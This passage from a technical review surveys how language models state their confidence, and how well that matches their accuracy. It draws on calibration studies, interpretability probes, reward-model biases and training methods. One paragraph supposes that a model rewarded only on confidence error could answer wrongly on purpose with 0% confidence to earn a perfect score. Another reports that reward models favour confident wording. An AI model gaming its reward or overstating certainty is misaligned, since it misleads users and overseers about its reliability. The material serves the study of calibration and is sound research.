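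The advantage is smaller still in the Brier scores, which Tian and colleagues computed after fitting a temperature to each signal. For GPT-4, answer frequency scored 0.077 and stated confidence 0.081 on trivia, and 0.186 and 0.185 on science. The difference was large only on TruthfulQA, where answer frequency scored 0.362 and stated confidence 0.245. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, which gives it a frequency of 1. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose low-confidence phrases much more often on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, so their phrases reflected something about those questions that their repeated answers didn't.

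### High, round numbers

Xiong and colleagues published a less encouraging result within weeks. They asked the model for one answer and one confidence on harder material, including arithmetic word problems, date calculations, counting, professional law and business ethics. These are the averages over eight sets of questions.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0% | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.1% | 0.525 |
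| Llama 2 70B | 43.6% | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7% | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0% | 0.627 |

Most of the stated numbers lay between 80% and 100%, and they were typically multiples of 5. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. A model whose stated confidence is nearly always close to 90% will look well calibrated on a test where it scores 90% and very badly calibrated on one where it scores 30%.

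On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-3.5 got 28% right with an ECE of 66% when it answered immediately. When prompted to work step by step, it got 80% right and its ECE fell to 10%. Its stated confidences still ranged from 80% to 100%, so the ECE fell because accuracy had risen closer to them. The AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4, also working step by step, got 93.6% right and had an ECE of only 6.4%, but it gave every answer a confidence of 100%, so its stated confidences couldn't be used to find the mistakes.

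Other prompts helped somewhat. In a comparison by Xiong and colleagues on five sets, GPT-3.5 had a lower average ECE when it listed several guesses than when it reasoned step by step (17.8% against 25.0%), and a higher average AUROC (0.652 against 0.564). Listing guesses lowered the ECE on three of the sets but raised it on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and date calculations. When it listed guesses, the model no longer worked through the problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 80% to 23%.

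Another method asks the model for its confidence in each step and multiplies these values, so five steps at 0.95 give 0.77. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on law questions from 37% to 27% but raised it on GSM8K from 10% to 22%. Telling the model that it was a "confident" or a "cautious" GPT made almost no difference.

Repeating the question improved the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones more than rewording it did. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five step-by-step answers from GPT-3.5 and used the share that agreed as the confidence score, AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.548 to 0.927. The gain was smaller on law (0.522 to 0.656) and negligible on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts (0.598 to 0.608).

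They also tried to combine the two approaches on GPT-4. In their best-calibrated method, the model ranks its guesses five times, and a program finds the probabilities that best explain how often each guess ranked above another. Compared with counting agreement, this cut the average ECE from 12.0% to 6.9% and left the AUROC about the same (0.669 and 0.676). The method uses only the order of the guesses and ignores the percentages, so the order seems to be more reliable than the percentages.

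### Confidence moves less than difficulty

Michael and colleagues call this pattern the hard-easy effect, a term from psychology for people's tendency to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. They preregistered their analysis plan before collecting data, then tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

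The nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions, so the results for individual question sets are more informative. These figures are for GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The law school questions are logic puzzles about schedules and orderings.

| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 96.9% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
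| Reading (SAT) | 93.1% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 85.3% | 93.3% | 86.1% | 82.6% |
| Logic (law school test) | 36.1% | 85.6% | 96.5% | 81.5% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points lower on the logic puzzles than on the science questions, but its confidence was only 6 points lower. o3 was instead underconfident on three of the four sets. Its stated confidence averaged around 80% almost regardless of subject, which was far too low where it was nearly always right and close to its accuracy on the trivia. The logic figures cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those for which all eleven models gave a usable reply.

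A model could be miscalibrated without human-like vanity if its stated confidence is a noisy signal of its accuracy, because the confidence will then vary less than the accuracy does. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 40% plus half its accuracy. At 80% accuracy it states 80% and appears perfectly calibrated. At 40% accuracy it states 60% and is overconfident by 20 points, and at 100% it states 90% and is underconfident by 10.

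Comparing different subjects can't isolate difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25 and asks for a guess at his age at death and the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The window can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculate the correct probability from official US life tables. For each age in the window, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add up the products.

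The models were overconfident for the one-year window, stating 34.2% on average when the true figure for their guesses was 9.6%, and underconfident for the twenty-year window, stating 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models.

| Measure on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
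| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Stated numbers that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The fourth row shows the hard-easy effect directly. With a coefficient of 0.73, overconfidence rises by about 7 points when the best possible guess is 10 points less likely to succeed, so stated confidence falls by roughly 3 points when it should fall by 10. For Claude Haiku 3 the coefficient was 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty.

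The life tables are public, and some models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues used another model to search the replies for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and well under 1% of those from the two Claude reasoning models. On the replies with no sign of memorisation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.071, both still lower than any chat model's. Memorisation may therefore explain some of the reasoning models' lead, but probably not all of it.

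Reasoning models were less reliable on HaluEval, another of the six sets, where the prompt supplied an answer and told the model that the answer was its own. About 52% of the supplied answers were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 95.7%, compared with 53.8% for o3. Both are reasoning models, and the difference suggests that some models accept an answer too readily when a prompt attributes it to them.

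### Where researchers could read both signals

Two of these studies also had token probabilities for some models. GPT-3 still returned them in 2023, and Xiong and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer tokens with the model's stated confidence. When the prompt asked for several guesses, the token probabilities were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on all five datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, they were better on four of the five.

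Token probabilities had an overall AUROC of 0.605 and stated confidence had 0.522, a gap that Xiong and colleagues call narrow. Since chance is 0.5, stated confidence was almost useless for ranking GPT-3's answers, and token probabilities were weak. Both were poorly calibrated, and neither was consistently better.

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The stated numbers had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) in most cases, and the token probabilities tended to be higher. But the models had written a short explanation before choosing an option, which inflates the probability of the chosen letter, as in Welch and colleagues' tests. The researchers concluded that this undermined the comparison and reported it only because they had committed to it in advance. They couldn't get usable token probabilities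 from DeepSeek's models or o3. GPT-4o's API returned probabilities for only five tokens, so they counted missing options as zero.

### Frontier models in 2026

*ConfidenceBench* tests only stated confidence, on 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, all written by one researcher and kept private so they can't enter training data. A quarter of them need spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter need precise calculation, and a third quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The last quarter ask for details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day.

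ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran every question three times per model and used the Brier score as their main measure. A random guess with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who has the model's accuracy and gives every answer that same accuracy as its confidence. With an accuracy of a, this forecaster scores a × (1 − a), which the last column shows.

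| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
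| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' percentages were quite informative. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was over 40% lower than the constant forecaster's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached the same score mainly by being right more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more informative than a constant, and Flash-Lite's was much worse than one, even though Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning also seemed to help GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at its low setting and 0.117 at standard. It scored 0.121 at the high setting, but differences that small are within the variation between runs.

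Part of the success comes from how the questions were chosen. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right on 88% of the calculations, 92% of the spatial questions, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with those accuracies who gave each category's accuracy as their confidence on every question in it would score about 0.157, halfway from 0.208 to 0.105. A model can likewise gain a lot by giving low confidence to unanswerable questions, such as one about a kiosk, which is easier than detecting a slip in its own arithmetic.

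The scores also depend on how refusals are counted. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, which carries an average penalty of 0.1875, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Most refusals across the models came from word questions where the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The test also has only one human volunteer and doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

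Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of percentages, and its more confident answers were steadily more likely to be right. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The prompt gives 25 as the number for a random guess, so the cluster there may show only that the model followed the instructions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's wording may shape the stated numbers this way, and their test can't separate that effect from any internal uncertainty the model has.

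## What a stated confidence reflects inside the model, and how training changes it

A model that writes "80%" generates the number as it generates any other text, one likely token after another. The number could restate the uncertainty in the answer's token probabilities, or it could come from a separate assessment of the answer. It could also reflect a style of communication learned from people, a possibility that *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as the main weakness of stated confidence. To find out which explanation is closest to the truth, researchers have compared how models word an answer with the answers they give when asked the same question again. They have also examined and altered activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each of its layers.

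### Hedged wording and repeated answers

Few users ask for a percentage, so most of them can judge a model's confidence only from its wording. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether that wording matches how consistently the model answers. They gave each answer two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, so "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores lower than "He was born in 1961". Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. For an answer that makes one claim,

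faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a model states a birth year without hedging and 8 of the 20 further answers contradict it, the faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6|, or 0.6. Correctness doesn't affect this score, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time is perfectly faithful if it states that year without hedging. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separately how well stated confidence agrees with an internal measure and how well it matches correctness.

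Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. They weighted every level of confidence equally when averaging the scores, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the largest Gemini to 0.70 on one set, and adding worked examples raised GPT-4 to 0.63. All other scores stayed below 0.60.

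Even a score of 0.70 is poor, because a model that hedged every answer equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75.

The 2024 models rarely hedged faithfully, but later work has improved faithfulness through prompting and training. *MetaFaith* (2025) used system prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its own uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models and added a step that rewrites answers with suitable hedges. The models scored 0.82 and 0.83 on a variant of the same measure. The untrained Llama 3.1 was mostly unfaithful when its answers were inconsistent, while the trained version was faithful at every level of confidence.

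### A rating formed before the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from their employer, Google. They showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose a confidence category. They focused on two tokens, the line break right after the answer and the colon right before the rating. A language model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so at the line break the model has the question and the answer but not yet the request for a rating. If those activations already contain information about confidence, the model assesses its answers without being asked.

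The researchers found the direction in which activations differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then pushed the activations along it, a method called steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon had the strongest effect at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

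They then copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer text was unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence questions did not lower it in this way.

In a third test, they stopped the model from using certain earlier tokens when it wrote the rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment instead of judging the answer afresh, but the line break can't be the only route, since blocking it left most ratings unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored assessment the dominant path and allow for others. The line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in most of the tests, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

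The stored assessment contains more than token probabilities. Six measures computed from the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Intervening at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a computation separate from the one that produced the answer.

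A rating that draws on more information isn't necessarily a better guide to correctness. On trivia, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). The 38% also measures how well activations predict the number the model writes, which they could do partly by reflecting a habit, such as giving higher ratings on familiar topics.

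Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that the extra information may be about how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In four models that answer directly, stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Steering Gemma 4 along the direction for stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. On this account, calibrated log-probabilities are a better guide than stated confidence to whether the answer is right.

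### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how closely the stated number is related to the model's actual chance of success. They used base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its chance of solving it. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts that were correct.

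Next they fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict accuracy and stated confidence separately. On held-out questions, the best probes for Qwen2.5 7B explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence, so the activations contain usable information about both.

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For the accuracy and stated-confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so moving the activations along the accuracy direction would hardly change the stated-confidence probe's output.

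A low cosine between two fitted probes is only weak evidence that the model encodes the two quantities separately, because different weights can predict the same quantity almost equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each quantity and removed them in turn. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the ten accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the ten confidence directions. The two signals overlap a little, since the best-matched combinations of the two sets had correlations no higher than 0.40, and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers.

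These results are compatible with those from Gemma, because a model can compute a rating, store it and write it out even if the rating misses most of the information about accuracy in the model's activations. The results do differ in degree, since Gemma's ratings tracked correctness moderately well (AUROC 0.71). Gemma was larger and rated a finished answer, whereas the smaller models rated their chances before attempting the problem, which is plausibly harder. Neither paper isolates the effect of size or timing, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether their result holds for larger models.

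The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions changed when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. For this test, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as the difference between the average activations of high and low cases. With the rating-only prompt, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. With the combined prompt, it fell as low as −0.63, so activations that went with higher confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem inflate the rating. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem therefore seems to have been enough to cause the change.

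Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. The probe estimated the chance of success on each question, and steering pushed the model to state roughly that figure. On competition mathematics, the ECE fell from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral, from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen and from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama. They conclude that the models contain the information but don't use it when stating confidence. However, the probe was fitted on questions with known answers, and steering mostly makes the model write the probe's estimate, so anyone with the access this requires could use the estimate directly.

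*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small group of model components that raise it whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only ten of them substantially improved calibration, but stronger adjustments also began to disrupt useful confidence signals.

### How preference training rewards confident wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared how models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families express certainty at different stages of training. Base models used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, but after RLHF they used more phrases of certainty.

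RLHF uses a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score replies. Zhou and colleagues had an openly available reward model score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

In the preference data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore disliked hedging but did not favor confident phrases. Plain statements may still affect users much as confident ones do, because participants in a separate test relied on the two about equally often, nearly 90% of the time.

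Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how a stated confidence score affects reward models. They took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models, in which one reply is known to be better, and attached a random confidence score to each. When two copies of the same reply differed only in their scores, the reward models consistently preferred the copy scored 7 to 10 over the copy scored 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad. Attaching the high score to the worse reply in a pair made the reward models choose it much more often.

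A model trained on such rewards would learn to state high numbers, and Leng and colleagues found that pattern in two pairs of models. Before preference training, the models spread their ratings over the 0 to 10 scale, while the later versions mostly used the top of it. This is consistent with the reward models' bias being the cause, but doesn't prove it.

They tried two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. On grade-school mathematics, this lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 6.44 points compared with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

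adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here the reward is for the reply without its confidence statement. If the reply scores 1 point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points and a confidence of 1 adds a full point. The formula penalises confident bad replies, but for any reply that the model expects to be above average, stating 100% gives the highest expected reward. Stating 70% is never the best choice under this formula.

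### Why a squared-error reward favours the true probability

A reward based on squared error does. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and the answer is correct with probability p. The outcome z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is −(c − z)². The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c = p. The table shows the expected penalty for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, with an absolute-error penalty, |c − z|, for comparison.

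| Stated confidence | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Training stated confidence with absolute error would teach the model to claim certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With squared error, a model that has a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 70%.

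*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's stated percentages with a squared-error loss. After the model answers a question and writes "Confidence:", the method takes the probability the model gives each number from 0 to 100. The loss is the average squared error of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "50" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70, when the answer is wrong and about 0.06 when it is right.

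The training data only need to mark each answer right or wrong, but Lin, Hilton and Evans had to give GPT-3 a target percentage based on its accuracy on similar questions. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions typically require several facts, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table gives ECE before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA | Average of the four other sets |
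|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 4.1% | 22.6% → 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1% → 42.1% | 31.5% → 25.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 67.7% → 10.3% | 38.0% → 21.0% |

The gains carried over to new kinds of question but were smaller. Qwen improved least, and its error on grade-school mathematics didn't change.

### Models that never try a low number

Reinforcement learning can use the same squared error as a reward, but a model then learns only from the confidence values it writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each problem in a large mathematics set from each of three open models. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

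They show that, for a model choosing among a fixed set of numbers, the training signal for each number is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" 99 times out of 100 and "30%" once. The expected penalty is 0.63 for "95%" and 0.21 for "30%", but the training signal for "30%" is only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the signal would be about 0.11, or 25 times as strong. ConfTuner's loss also gives a weak signal to numbers the model considers unlikely, although it covers all 101 numbers at once and doesn't depend on which one the model writes.

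An existing method called RLCR gives a model one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

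Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's own result, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. These targets average 0.6, the success rate, so they still steer the model towards the true probability while separating right answers from wrong ones. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. For wrong answers, they trained the model only on what confidence to state, so it didn't learn to copy the faulty reasoning.

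The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.4% | 0.719 | 46.9% | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 31.5% | 0.732 | 51.5% | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 14.5% | 0.824 | 31.2% | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT only | 14.2% | 0.799 | 25.5% | 0.612 |
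| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6% | 0.863 | 18.2% | 0.713 |

RLCR helped considerably even without CalibSFT, so starting with a narrow range of stated confidence values slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Adding CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, with little change in accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, stated confidence remained poorly calibrated, and supervised training alone made it worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

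### Teaching a small model to state its success rate

The same shortage of low numbers ruined a preregistered experiment. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which gave almost every trivia answer the maximum confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, close to chance. Cacioli aimed to train the model to state in one reply what ten replies would reveal. The model answered 2,000 training questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

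The registered plan kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. The AUROC on new questions fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, so under the plan's rules the project should have stopped.

Cacioli then ran an unregistered version with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the trained model stated almost only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at the lower level and 77.1% at the higher, so both were off by more than 17 points. Accuracy fell to 49.7%. It had fallen as much under the first plan, so the wrong answers in the training data were probably not the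 cause.

For comparison, Cacioli measured the entropy of the original model's probabilities for the first answer token, which takes one run and no training, and got an AUROC of 0.701. The trained model's stated confidence scored higher, but the two scores cover different sets of answers because training changed what the model answered. The model had also been trained to state its confidence using 2,000 questions with known answers. A linear probe fitted to the original model's activations on those same questions is a fairer comparison, and it reached 0.805 in the planned configuration. Even after successful training, the model's stated confidence was less informative about correctness than its activations had been before training.

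Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the number of correct answers among the ten samples that supplied the targets. Counting the correct answers requires the answer key, so a user who asks ten times can see only whether the answers agree.

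## Measuring agreement across repeated samples

Without an answer key, a user can still ask a model the same question ten times and check how far the answers agree. In all such methods, a program draws k answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes a score from the groups.

### Voting on the answer

Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) at Google studied problems where the model reasons before it answers. The usual method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step and so produces a single reasoning trace. Their method, self-consistency, samples 40 traces and picks the most common final answer.

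"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives an example in which Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model has to say how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, it subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. In one sampled response, it subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60. In another, it places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. Both samples give the right answer, 25. The method picks the most common answer among the samples, so it relies on correct reasoning agreeing on an answer more often than mistaken reasoning does.

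Voting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) from 56.5% to 74.4%. The researchers could read PaLM's token probabilities, so they also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM gave the text that led to it.

| How the 40 answers counted | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no vote | 56.5% |
| Votes weighted by the probability of the whole text | 59.9% |
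| Votes weighted by the same probability, corrected for length | 74.1% |
| One vote per answer | 74.4% |

The length-corrected weights made almost no difference because they were nearly equal. PaLM gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it could not distinguish well between them. Counting each sampled answer once also makes sense in principle, because sampling already produces answers in proportion to their probability, and weighting them would count that probability twice.

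Repeated sampling produced a confidence score as a by-product. On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, called answer frequency, correlated strongly with accuracy, and the paper suggested using a low share as a sign of low confidence. The researchers had access to the probabilities, so closed APIs were not the reason for using answer frequency, and they found that simple counting chose answers just as well.

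### What answer frequency estimates

Each sample at temperature 1 gives answer A with the model's total probability for A, so counting answers estimates the sums over reasoning traces and wordings that no program could work out directly:

expected share of A = Σ P(trace | question) × Σ P(wording | question, trace)

Answer frequency therefore describes the same output distribution as the token probabilities, so it isn't an independent check on the model. If chat tuning has made that distribution overconfident, the answer frequencies will be overconfident too.

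The share of samples that give an answer is an unbiased estimate of the model's probability for that answer only under two conditions. First, the temperature has to be 1. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.5 or 0.7, which sharpens the distribution and usually raises the share of the most common answer. Second, the answer has to be chosen separately from the samples that score it. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one in a batch of ten has an average share of 0.62, because it was chosen for coming up more often in that batch. Scoring the chosen answer against ten fresh samples avoids this bias.

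### Semantic entropy

A voting program has to detect when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and option letters. Wang and colleagues noted that the method could extend to open text given a good way to tell whether two answers agree. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used such a test to compute semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each question.

The program puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "He was born in Paris in 1961" entails "He was born in Paris", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they make different claims. A separate model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, checks each pair of answers. Its input includes the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't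 state anything.

The program compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and that member entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. When the researchers checked 300 answers by hand, the program's judgements were right 92.7% of the time on trivia (TriviaQA) and 95.5% on questions about a passage (CoQA).

As in the Paris example, the program adds up the string probabilities in each group and takes the entropy over the groups:

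semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

For ten answers the highest possible value is 2.30 (ln 10), when they have ten equally likely meanings.

A program finds only the groups that turn up in its samples, so it has to estimate the entropy. The formula in the 2023 paper averages −ln p over the groups, weighting them equally. For the Paris example's groups of 0.9 and 0.1, that gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2, or 1.20, while the true entropy is 0.33. Aichberger and colleagues called the estimator improper because a model produces strings, and meanings can't be sampled from it directly. They instead estimate each group's probability from its share of the samples, weight the groups by those shares, and report that this works better in practice.

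The 2023 experiments used OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest.

| Measure | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of different meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average number of meanings, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |

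Semantic entropy ranked answers by likely correctness better than entropy over strings did, and its lead over length-corrected string entropy widened with more samples. On trivia questions, counting the distinct meanings among the sampled answers did nearly as well without using probabilities. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a low threshold, but stricter and looser criteria gave similar results.

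Raising the temperature made answers more varied but less accurate, and the best AUROC came at 0.5. Semantic entropy measured at 0.5 reflects a sharpened distribution, which is fine for ranking answers but not for estimating the model's own probabilities. Users of APIs that fix the temperature at 1 can't use this setting.

### Counting answers in place of adding probabilities

The 2023 method did not work on GPT-4, which returned only text at the time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a version called discrete semantic entropy, which uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90.

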